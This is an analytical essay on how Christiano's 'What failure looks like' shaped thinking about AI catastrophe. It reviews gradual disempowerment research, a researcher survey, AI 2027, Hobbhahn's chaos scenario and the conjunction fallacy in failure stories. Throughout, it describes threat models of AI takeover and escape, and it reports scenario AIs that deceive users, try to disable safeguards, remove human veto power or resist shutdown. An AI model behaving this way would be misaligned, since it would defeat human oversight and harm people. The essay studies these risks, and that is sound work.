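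Zack M. Davis, who nominated the essay for the vote, did not understand Part II on first reading, but later came to see it as a treacherous turn spread across many systems. Davis already knew the older story well, and a beginner who didn't would have had more trouble. Rohin Shah agreed with other commenters that the essay was light on concrete details, but he found its stories much more compelling as descriptions of the future than the usual ones, which he thought tended to describe a world where people ignore the problem. He said Part II in particular was the kind of scenario he was trying to prevent. Another reviewer valued the essay in its own right and as a foil to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research, and strongly recommended including it in the collection.

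None of these people describes changing their mind about how catastrophe would happen. Shah, for example, already knew Christiano's arguments for gradual AI progress, and his newsletter had linked to the essay within two weeks of publication.

### The survey of researchers

The only numbers on what people expected come from a survey of leading researchers in AI safety and governance, published in 2021 by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that it had happened through each of five scenarios or an "other" category. Two of the scenarios were the halves of Christiano's essay, and a third, "Superintelligence", was the older picture of sudden takeover.

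| Scenario | Average probability |
|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | 18% |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | 16% |
| Superintelligence | 16% |
| War and misuse of AI, together | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

Clarke and Martin later pointed out that the first three scenarios together covered about half of the estimated risk. They thought the true share was somewhat higher, because several respondents who chose "other" had described variations on these three.

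Researchers gave the first two rows, which cover the two halves of Christiano's essay, about twice the probability they gave Bostrom's sudden takeover, but that ratio depends partly on how the survey divided the options. People who split probability among a list of options tend to spread it fairly evenly. Someone with no opinion, who gave each of the six categories the same weight, would have put about 33% on the essay and 17% on sudden takeover, almost exactly what the researchers gave on average. The older picture also comes in two versions, one with outer and one with inner misalignment. If the survey had listed them separately, as it did with the halves of the essay, sudden takeover might well have drawn more of the total.

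Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. In his guide, Nanda summarises the survey as finding that opinions were often polarised, although on average respondents rated the five scenarios about equally plausible. An average of 16% for Part II could come from a group in which most people thought it very unlikely and a few were almost sure of it.

Two years after Christiano posted the essay, it was established enough that researchers surveying their colleagues about what they feared used its two halves as standard answers. The survey can't show whether views had changed, because nobody had asked the same kind of people the same question before 2019. The respondents also worked in the field, so their answers are a poor guide to what people taking an introductory course believed.

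### Did it change anyone's picture?

The AGI Safety Fundamentals course changed how one participant in its first round imagined AI, but the participant credited Ngo's essay on goals and agency, not "What failure looks like". They had never considered that a very capable AI might not pursue goals at all, since popular introductions, including Yudkowsky's, seemed to take goals for granted. Someone else who had worked through the readings felt able to name the main threat scenarios and fit new facts into existing categories. That is a gain in understanding, but a person can learn that a scenario exists without finding it any more likely.

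A newcomer in 2022 or 2025 might also picture a gradual failure for other reasons. Researchers had been moving away from sudden takeover before the essay came out, and the debate about takeoff speeds continued independently of it. Progress in deep learning probably mattered more. Someone who came to the subject after using chatbots at work had seen companies release AI to millions of customers and improve it step by step. That person would have found it harder to imagine a secret machine in a sealed laboratory than a reader of Bostrom did in 2014. The essay may have been popular partly because it matched what people were already seeing.

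The essay's readers were also unusual, because people who apply for an eight-week course on AI safety have normally heard a case for worrying about AI already. Many would have come across the slower scenarios eventually. The courses that assigned Christiano's essay also assigned Bostrom and other texts on misalignment, so even a clear change in participants' beliefs would not show which reading had caused it.

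On this evidence, the essay very probably gave newcomers a short text and a convenient name for a kind of failure that previously had neither. Nanda's guide and the wording of the survey are hard to explain otherwise. The essay plausibly also made many newcomers more inclined to expect gradual failure, but the support for that is mostly indirect. The evidence that it replaced the older picture is weak. In nearly every syllabus that shows its neighbouring readings, it appears close to material on deception, power-seeking or an intelligence explosion.

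### A study that could tell

A simple experiment could settle part of this. Before the first reading, course organisers would ask participants to describe in a paragraph how AI might cause a catastrophe. The question would need to be open, because participants could learn the answers from a list of scenarios. The organisers would then randomly assign discussion groups to read either Christiano's essay or a text of similar length, such as the extract on the intelligence explosion. They would repeat the question a week later and again after six months. People who didn't know which text a participant had read would score the answers for how fast the catastrophe unfolds, how many AI systems take part, whether they use force, and whether humans could recover.

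The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose it had 150 participants, the size of the Cambridge cohort, and 60% of those who read the essay described a gradual failure, compared with 40% of the others. The study would have about a 70% chance of detecting even this large difference by the usual statistical standard. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points would require nearly 800 participants, and more in practice because members of a discussion group influence each other. BlueDot has trained enough people to make this feasible.

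Such an experiment would measure the essay's effect on readers now, when almost everyone has used AI and many have heard of gradual disempowerment. Measuring its effect in 2019 would require collecting what newcomers wrote before and after it came out that March, such as forum introductions or training applications, and comparing those who had come across the essay with those who hadn't. The Cambridge course can't provide writing from before the essay, since its first participants arrived two years later.

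## Whether attention moved from sudden to gradual catastrophe

Many people who picture a gradual AI catastrophe today know it as "gradual disempowerment", a newer name than any of Christiano's. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its civilisation as AI improves step by step, even if AI systems never band together to seize power. The paper and the research that followed it are the best evidence that attention has moved away from sudden takeover. But the stories of AI catastrophe that reached the most readers in 2025 were still about takeover, so whether attention moved depends on whose attention one counts.

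### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do now partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. Each therefore has to keep people reasonably well and willing to cooperate. AI that did the same jobs better and more cheaply would remove that need.

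Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make what people want because people spend those wages. If AI does the work, most people lose their income and with it most of their influence over what companies produce. Managers who hand decisions to AI also gain an advantage over those who don't, as in Critch's Production Web.

Culture depends on people because ideas have always needed human minds to spread. Beliefs that ruined the people who held them therefore tended to die out. Once AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and also exchange ideas with each other, beliefs that harm people can spread without this check.

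A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and all of them can refuse. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. If half the workforce goes on strike, the government loses 40% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If taxes on AI companies later supply 90% of the revenue and taxes on work supply the other 10%, the government loses only 5% in the same strike.

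*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to rentier states, which live mainly on oil or other resources and depend little on their citizens' labour. The paper proposes that governments tax the use of AI before they lose their reason to care about citizens. It overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments in fact spend heavily on their citizens, so the two countries are good examples of how people can be prosperous and still have little political power.

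Each of these changes would be less dangerous if the other two systems stayed the same. Voters could ask the state to share out AI profits, for instance. But AI companies can use their wealth to lobby the state and shape what voters read, and a state that depends on those companies for taxes has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect the losses to reinforce each other until people can't reverse them.

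### What the paper owes to the essay

Kulveit and colleagues credit Christiano's essay in two places, and their scenario has much in common with Part I. In both, people may grow richer while they lose influence, and anyone who holds back loses out to competitors.

Both halves of *What failure looks like* assume that researchers have failed to solve intent alignment, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if each AI system does what its operator wants. For example, a ministry's AI might never falsify a figure or resist an order. The ministry would still need the public a little less each year, and nobody would have told the AI to prevent this.

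Some later papers connect their arguments to Christiano's essay. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls his story of influence-seeking the "nearest informal ancestor" of its own argument about how AI training can wear down human oversight. It also claims that this can happen without competition. A single AI that cares only about people's welfare could rationally remove their power to overrule it, because its objective includes only a small penalty for doing so.

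Others leave the essay out of the history. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) presents gradual scenarios as a new class, and the four works he names are all from 2025. Readers who learn the subject from papers like this one could adopt a picture close to Christiano's without hearing of him.

### Many small harms and one collapse

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, had already proposed a different kind of gradual catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms build up and weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

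Her example is set in 2040. Faked evidence has made reasonable public debate almost impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories design pathogens with AI. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to handle.

This story doesn't require an AI that seeks power. Its ending is also less gradual than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, and resembles the cascade in Part II of Christiano's essay. But Kasirzadeh's survivors would mainly face ruins, rather than the powerful AI systems that would remain after Christiano's cascade. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defends a similar possibility, in which harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth worsen each other and together amount to a catastrophe.

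Kasirzadeh wanted to connect two groups who usually don't engage with each other's arguments: those who worry about extinction and those who worry about present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. She described the decisive view, in which catastrophe is sudden, as the predominant narrative and a large influence on how most people imagine the risk. If she was right, the older picture still dominated five years after Christiano's essay.

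Jedlička objects that feedback only makes matters worse in the scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group. Society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas he expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives. This is a fair criticism of scenarios that extend current trends, though the conflict he expects might make the path less gradual without making it safer. The criticism also applies to Part I, although Christiano does mention popular movements for reform and gives a reason why they would fail.

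### Who would lose power?

In 2020, Tom Davidson tested Hanson's objection to the essay against economic research. He later spent a couple of days on the newer argument and published rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He found that the convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans holding the power.

He argued that people who lose their wages can still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%. As long as people have the money, they also decide which films and ideas sell. He couldn't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people, would lose power. If alignment is solved, they will have honest, superhuman advisers to warn them. He guessed that coherent scenarios in which everyone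 loses power despite aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Defenders of the paper replied that shares and bank accounts are only as safe as the state that enforces property rights, and the state's loyalty is also in doubt. They also expect AI in a government to serve the institution, regardless of who is nominally in charge. They gave the example of the British tax authority, which descends from officials who collected customs for medieval kings. It still collects in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over the money. Another participant answered that English kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown, which is closer to the traditional picture of a takeover.

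The example partly supports both sides. People can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but powerful people usually notice the loss and resist. Davidson's doubts therefore seem strongest when applied to the people at the very top of society. He accepts that competition could take power from nearly everyone else without anyone trying to seize it. Someone who owns no shares in AI companies may not care much whether a few hundred people are still in charge.

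Davidson also considered AI that is mildly misaligned and doesn't seek power. He compared it to a version of Christiano's "going out with a whimper" with somewhat better alignment, and thought it worth taking seriously. But he doubted that it would last, because millions of AI systems thinking more than a hundred times faster than people would be working on alignment for years. Either they would make progress and become steadily more trustworthy, or they would be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case the danger would again be AI that seeks power.

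Matthew Barnett questioned whether the outcome would be bad at all. In a comment under Kulveit's announcement of the paper, he noted that the aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. But aristocrats lost power to other humans. Whether handing the future to AI would be similar depends on how much the lives and aims of AI systems matter, and we can't learn that from the history of the aristocracy.

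### Why people change the subject

Davidson suggested leaving the problem for later, since a gradual danger gives people time to study it with AI's help. Kulveit had already answered a similar suggestion in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a February 2025 essay about his conversations with critics. He argued that by the time anyone has a trustworthy superintelligence, weaker AI will already have changed the companies and governments that build it. The superintelligence will serve those institutions, and ordinary people can't assume it will serve them too.

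The shell game in his title refers to moving the problem around. When he explains that people may lose their economic power, his listeners say the state will redistribute income. If he says the state may stop needing citizens, they answer that culture and democracy will protect people. If he doubts that too, they point to the economy or to new laws. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but each relies on a system that AI is weakening at the same time as the others.

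He calls it a flinch when listeners turn to a more familiar danger, sometimes by saying that he is only retelling Christiano's story about influence-seeking patterns. He partly blames careers and funding, which have developed around other ways of thinking about AI risk. He guessed that fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously.

Several commenters gave simpler explanations. One stopped after the summary because they expected faster progress and more concentrated power than the paper does. Others said that people don't have time to evaluate every large theory about AI, and one wanted a detailed example of what the abstract arguments might look like in practice. These explanations seem at least as likely as a flinch. The case for gradual disempowerment is also at a real disadvantage because it consists mostly of arguments about incentives, while a reader can follow a takeover story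 from one event to the next.

### Trying to measure it

Kulveit's argument still reached an academic audience quickly, appearing at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. A forum post, *Human empowerment in an AI society*, calls gradual disempowerment one of the central failure modes of advanced AI. Another, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, is by a writer who was relatively new to AI safety. Newcomers rarely say which reading shaped their picture of AI catastrophe, but this writer's model grew mostly out of recent work on gradual disempowerment.

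Researchers have since tried to work out what to measure. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that figures on how widely people use AI aren't enough, because a programmer who has AI write all their code may have become more powerful. It suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the American policy research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model the problem mathematically. They advise organisations to track how many humans belong to the coalitions that can settle a decision. If AI systems replace two members of a five-person committee that decides by majority, every majority still includes a human. If they replace a third, the AI systems can decide alone, although the third replacement looked no different from the first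 two. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they still have enough human expertise to take decisions back.

The chance of taking control back is also central to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which treats permanent disempowerment as an outcome separate from extinction. It describes human influence on a scale from 0 to 1. A low score counts as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the right to change the rules.

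*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for one person who relies on an AI adviser. The index is what the person could have achieved without the adviser minus what they can now expect to achieve, both judged by the goals they started with. The paper leaves for later the case in which the adviser changes what the person wants. That is a large omission, since the argument about culture is largely about AI changing what people want.

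*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for warning signs in people's actual use of chatbots. It counts following an AI's advice as disempowerment only if this distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to judgements or actions that aren't truly their own. It also predicts that people will compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with independent AI systems. These measures could one day help detect a slow loss of influence early, but so far they are mostly definitions, and a bad score for individuals would not show that humanity as a whole was losing control.

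### What most people read in 2025

Outside this research, the older picture of sudden catastrophe still drew a lot of attention. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. A fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and within months each system is designing a better successor. One of these systems turns out to be misaligned, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and regains control of its systems, which leaves enormous power with a small group of people. In the other, it keeps racing against China, and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

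Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares followed in September with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, it will have goals nobody intended and will wipe out humanity. Like Christiano, they warn readers not to trust the details of any one scenario. But their story is about a single AI that escapes its developer's control and secretly gathers resources, which is close to what Bostrom described in 2014.

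Political debate in 2026 has also centred on superintelligence. The word makes people think of a threshold that one laboratory might cross, and governments can at least try to forbid a company from crossing it. They have no obvious target if the danger comes from thousands of reasonable decisions to automate. Even so, people have started to mix the language of sudden and gradual catastrophe. An October 2025 public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence listed economic obsolescence and disempowerment among its concerns, as well as extinction.

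*AI 2027* mixes gradual and sudden catastrophe, and part of it might be mistaken for Christiano's writing. In the ending where humanity dies, AIs first run a booming economy for a couple of years. People who have lost their jobs receive generous support, and politicians come to depend on AI advice.

### A third picture

Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. He used to expect something like "What failure looks like", but with AI systems scheming against people much earlier. By January 2025 he had changed his mind. *Catastrophe through Chaos* describes what he now considers the typical way for things to go wrong, though he doesn't say that they probably will.

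In his story, developers can align AI well enough to make it extremely valuable, but they don't know how to align a superintelligence. AI agents regularly deceive their users and try to switch off their safeguards. Companies catch most of these attempts and keep using the systems because they are so useful. At least three companies are within six months of each other, so none of them dares to stop.

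The step from AI that can transform the economy to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. During that time, several dangers become serious at once:

- war between countries that fear falling behind
- a government or group that uses AI to cause mass harm, perhaps with a new pandemic
- a company that grows too powerful for any government to control
- a country that uses its lead to dominate the others
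- AI that escapes everyone's control

Hobbhahn compares the mood to the Cold War and the confusion to the start of the First World War. Everyone acts plausibly given their incentives and pressures, everyone blames someone else, and one of the dangers leads to an irreversible disaster. He can't say which one, and he finds this unsatisfying because researchers have no obvious problem to work on first.

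His change of mind confirms that at least one established researcher had used Christiano's story as his default picture of catastrophe. He replaced it with a scenario that also has many AI systems and a period of wide deployment, but AI takeover is only one of several ways it can end. This scenario is neither gradual disempowerment nor the story of a single secretive machine.

### Why both pictures survive

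Both pictures persist because the speed of takeoff determines which one applies, as Christiano acknowledged in the essay. Someone who expects AI to go from useful to overwhelming in a few weeks has little reason to imagine automated police forces and legislatures, because nobody would have time to build them, while anyone expecting the change to take ten years has to ask what those systems would be doing in the meantime. Christiano put the odds of a fast takeoff at about one in three, so the older picture of sudden catastrophe still deserved a good deal of attention.

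Kulveit also concedes that gradual disempowerment matters most if no rapid loss of control comes first, and he considers the risk of a rapid loss unacceptably high. He adds that the gradual problem makes coups more likely, because a population that has already lost its jobs and political influence would be easier to overthrow.

Some of this overlap is easy to miss because "gradual" can describe a fairly fast process. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares it to "slow takeoff", since both are slow only by the standards of the usual scenarios. He regards gradual disempowerment as the baseline even if researchers solve alignment. A commenter under Kulveit's February essay worried that most readers would imagine many decades, when the process might take anywhere from a few months to several years. On that timeline, it could be over as quickly as the events of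 *AI 2027*. The causes would still differ, since AI systems act against people in *AI 2027*, while gradual disempowerment happens because people stop being necessary.

### What a count of attention could show

Citations and syllabi give some evidence of how far attention has moved, but both can mislead. Citations of *Gradual Disempowerment* would show that researchers discuss it, but not that they agree with it. Jedlička, for example, cites it to argue against it. Syllabi show what teachers consider important, but a course can name a threat and leave the reading on it optional, as the MIT course did.

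Funding calls are better evidence of priorities, because money is limited. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, published a list of technical work it wanted to support, and the list linked to "What failure looks like". Hobbhahn's and Kulveit's essays, published within the previous ten days, also linked to it. So people with three different purposes still found the essay worth linking to six years after it came out. But the link in the funding call doesn't show how much money went to each kind of risk, so a list of grants sorted by the catastrophe they were meant to prevent would be more informative.

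Any count also has to allow for the field's growth. Suppose 20 out of 100 articles on AI catastrophe in 2019 described a gradual failure, and 200 out of 1,000 did in 2025. The number of such articles would have grown tenfold, but their share would still be 20%. Researchers could randomly sample articles from each year and record how quickly people lose control in each one and whether AI systems turn against them. They should count books, news reports and political speeches separately from research papers, because a single total would mix a few hundred specialists with the much larger public that has read only about superintelligence.

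## What one failure story teaches and what it hides

Courses and articles about AI catastrophe often begin with a story, because beginners can follow events more easily than a chain of arguments. Christiano thought people needed a realistic story to see what the risk was, while some commenters thought any single story would mislead them.

### Why Christiano told a story

In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that people particularly need to understand failure in a "business as usual" scenario. He wanted to separate doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about things that would make it worse, such as fast takeoff, war or people being "asleep at the wheel". A beginner who hears Bostrom's version first and doesn't believe that AI could go from modest to overwhelming within days may dismiss the whole risk, since that story depends on the jump. A reader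 of Christiano's essay can still reject the jump, but needs another reason to think that slower progress would be safe.

The objections to the essay suggest that this worked fairly well. Hanson wrote about what agents cost their employers and Ngo about whether powerful systems would keep each other in check, and neither objection depends on how fast AI improves.

Another of Christiano's reasons, which he gave to Shulman, was that images of robot armies make people underestimate how hard alignment is.

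Shah and some other readers found the essay convincing despite its lack of detail. Habryka, who promoted it to LessWrong's curated posts, expected the essay and the discussion below it to serve as a reference for quite a while. But a beginner with a twenty-minute reading assignment probably won't reach the discussion, which contains most of the warnings about the story.

### What the story leaves out

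In the highest-rated of these comments, Wei Dai argued that AI risk is disjunctive, meaning that catastrophe could happen in many different ways, so even a broad story may not cover most of the probability. Dai offered five more scenarios, and Christiano sorted them into separate problems and factors that would make his own scenarios worse.

| Dai's scenario | How Christiano sorted it |
|---|---|
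| AI-powered propaganda leaves everyone effectively insane | Separate problem |
| Groups of people settle the universe with AI's help, and each builds its own utopia, some of them terrible | Separate problem |
| AI-run companies merge until one AI controls a country's whole economy, then turns on humanity | Risk factor |
| AI systems fix their values too early, perhaps to make merging easier, and get human values badly wrong | Separate problem |
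| Sudden takeover happens after all, for example because plenty of hardware is waiting when someone finds the last missing idea | Risk factor |

Christiano set out to describe only what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. Even if they solve it, an AI that does exactly what its users want could still help them build a terrible utopia, though he thought aligned AI might help people deal with that danger. He added that if AI drives many of the biggest changes ahead, many risks will be associated with it.

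Dai didn't understand the sorting. Propaganda that drives people insane looked to Dai like an extreme case of Part I, where machine learning makes persuasion much more powerful, and the merging companies looked like a separate problem from alignment. Dai also asked whether the category should change what people do, and Christiano didn't answer.

Part of the disagreement arose because Dai had taken "failure" to mean any failure to prevent AI risk. Dai had missed the sentence that limits the essay to intent alignment, partly because a bug on another site that displays LessWrong posts had spoiled the formatting. A beginner could easily miss that sentence even with the formatting intact. Dai worried that a vivid story would stick in readers' minds, and that unless the writer strongly emphasized that it was one risk out of many, they might think it was "the main or only thing they have to worry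 about".

The 2021 survey of researchers gives Dai some support, because respondents on average assigned about two thirds of the probability to scenarios other than the essay's.

Tobias Baumann also listed omissions. AI systems or people might fail to cooperate and leave everyone worse off, conflicts between powerful actors might cause immense harm, and new technology might change people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse today. He suggested it might be best to do without tales of doom altogether.

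### Why a detailed story seems likely

Research on how people judge probability supports Baumann's distrust of stories. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda to 142 students as a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. When asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

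Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. To check whether students had understood "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, they had another group rate the probability of each statement on a scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. Later studies found the fallacy in a range of populations and tasks, according to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*.

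Professional forecasters make the same mistake about world events. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of the 115 participants to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The estimates averaged 0.14% without the invasion and 0.47% with it. Adding the invasion should have lowered the estimate but more than tripled it, because it gave the forecasters a reason why relations might break down. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a LessWrong post, applies the lesson to futurists and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds.

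The same arithmetic applies to a story about AI. Suppose it has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. The whole story is then about twice as likely to be wrong as right, even though each step is likely.

The result depends heavily on whether the steps are independent. If the five steps always happened together, the chance would be 80%, and if each made the others less likely, it could be close to zero. The steps in Christiano's essay probably make each other somewhat more likely, since a country that lets AI run its police will be more willing to let it run the army. If so, multiplying their probabilities as though they were independent would make his story look less likely than it is.

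A single story can also lead people to underestimate the overall chance of catastrophe. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance. The chance that at least one happens is about 40%. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probabilities from scenarios tend to favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. A beginner with one vivid story in mind may therefore overestimate the chance of that story and still underestimate the overall danger.

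Christiano avoided both mistakes by warning that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely while standing by his general claim about influence-seekers. Unfortunately, he did so in the essay's last two sentences, after readers had pictured generals whose orders nobody obeys. He also gave few details in most scenes, which required fewer assumptions but led to complaints that Part II was vague.

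80,000 Hours had a similar difficulty with its profile of AI as a global problem, which includes a short story about a very fast takeover. A reader complained that the story skipped all the intermediate steps and just said that one day everyone dies. The profile's author replied that any guess about the technology involved would make the story less likely and would probably be wrong.

Teachers can reduce the problem without giving up stories. People make far fewer conjunction errors when they think about numbers of cases, so a teacher could ask how many of 100 possible futures contain the whole story and how many contain some other AI catastrophe. Teachers could also present several stories. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) asks readers to imagine that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly, then considers different scenarios that could have led there.

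### Is it like *The Terminator*?

Baumann's advice is hard to follow because most beginners already have a story from films. In March 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper tried to correct that story on the podcast *The Weeds*. She said that AI risk doesn't look much like *The Terminator*, and that people who imagine robots coming to loathe humanity will naturally find the idea ridiculous. She thought the cigarette company Philip Morris was a better comparison.

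The blogger skluug disagreed in *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not*, published in March 2022. Skluug pointed out that the film is about the basic worry that people may create AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Skynet, the film's military AI, attacks because it sees humans as a threat, not because it hates them. In the sequel, it fights back when they try to switch it off.

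skluug's main example of a softened picture was Dylan Matthews's Vox article on Christiano's essay, whose headline promised a disaster that would be "creepier" than *The Terminator*. Like Shulman in 2019, skluug objected that Matthews had treated influence as persuasion. In a reply under skluug's post, apparently from Matthews, the writer admitted not having seen the film for a while and promised to be clearer about "influence".

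skluug thought people denied the comparison mainly because they didn't want to sound crazy, and called this dishonest as well as short-sighted. The film seems silly to many people largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it. An expert who says that AI risk is nothing like that, and then describes an AI exterminating humanity, will leave listeners wondering what they have misunderstood. Matt Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper for the podcast, took up the argument in *The case for Terminator analogies* and agreed that the film was a good way to frame the discussion.

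Others answered that busy engineers and officials may not listen to anyone who brings up a science-fiction film. They also thought people learn from the film that the danger comes from robot bodies and that humans can win the fight. skluug accepted much of this and withdrew the charge of dishonesty as too idealistic, because whether one thing is "like" another is very subjective. But skluug still worried that "not like Terminator" would leave listeners with no picture of the risk. One commenter said the comparison seemed to make the risk feel more real to people. Another suggested testing different messages on focus groups, and that would be the best way to settle the matter.

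skluug was right about the Vox article, and the film does correct the idea that machines would never use force. But it also brings back the picture Christiano was trying to replace, in which a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous and attacks. A beginner who thinks of Skynet while reading the essay will understand how Part II could end, but may overlook the years in which people gradually hand over their companies, police forces and armies.

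### From a picture to a choice of work

The story a beginner remembers may also influence what they decide to work on. There is little direct evidence of this, so the connections below are mostly inference:

- Someone who pictures Part I would probably look for better oversight and measurement, such as ways to judge an AI's work when people can't check it themselves.
- Someone who pictures Part II would be more interested in detecting hidden goals, perhaps by examining how a model reaches its decisions or testing how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.
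- Someone who pictures Critch's Production Web would study institutions and competition, including how companies or countries could agree to slow down together.

The choice matters because success in one area may do little to help with the others. Better measurements won't expose a system that performs well only to gain influence. A test for hidden goals will find nothing wrong with an AI that openly does what its company wants, even if competition between such companies is pushing people out of the economy.

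A few sources do connect failure stories with specific work. Critch used his own story to argue that newcomers should study bargaining between AI-run companies and countries. When Zvi Mowshowitz asked what to do if the failure in Christiano's essay had already happened, a commenter suggested getting a job at a company that controls an important algorithm. A May 2019 proposal to work on aligning recommendation systems included a link to *What failure looks like*, as did the June 2022 announcement of a research group on complex systems. Both subjects suit the essay, but the links don't show that the essay led anyone to choose them.

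Lawsen's *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* suggests that people who work on alignment might want to have a particular scenario in mind that they are trying to prevent. The post offers several, including terrorists who use AI to plan an attack, a model that acts like a dangerous person, and systems that please their supervisors but fail together after a shock. Lawsen also warns that forecasts that break a failure story into a series of claims, as Joe Carlsmith's report does, can miss important dangers, because the calculation leaves out catastrophes that can happen even if one of the claims is false.

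In the comments under the post, a reader who planned to teach it alongside Christiano's essay matched the scenarios with types of research that might help. Lawsen was considering starting instead with a research programme and working out which scenarios it would address. That seems a better exercise for a beginner who already has a favourite story, because it also shows which dangers the research would not address. Lawsen also wanted to estimate how dangerous one scenario would remain if people solved another.

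Dai's unanswered question about categories also matters here. An alignment researcher can reasonably leave propaganda or badly designed utopias to others only if others are working on them. A newcomer who mistakes the essay for a complete list of AI risks might choose sensibly between working on better measurement and searching for hidden goals, but never learn that those other problems also need people.
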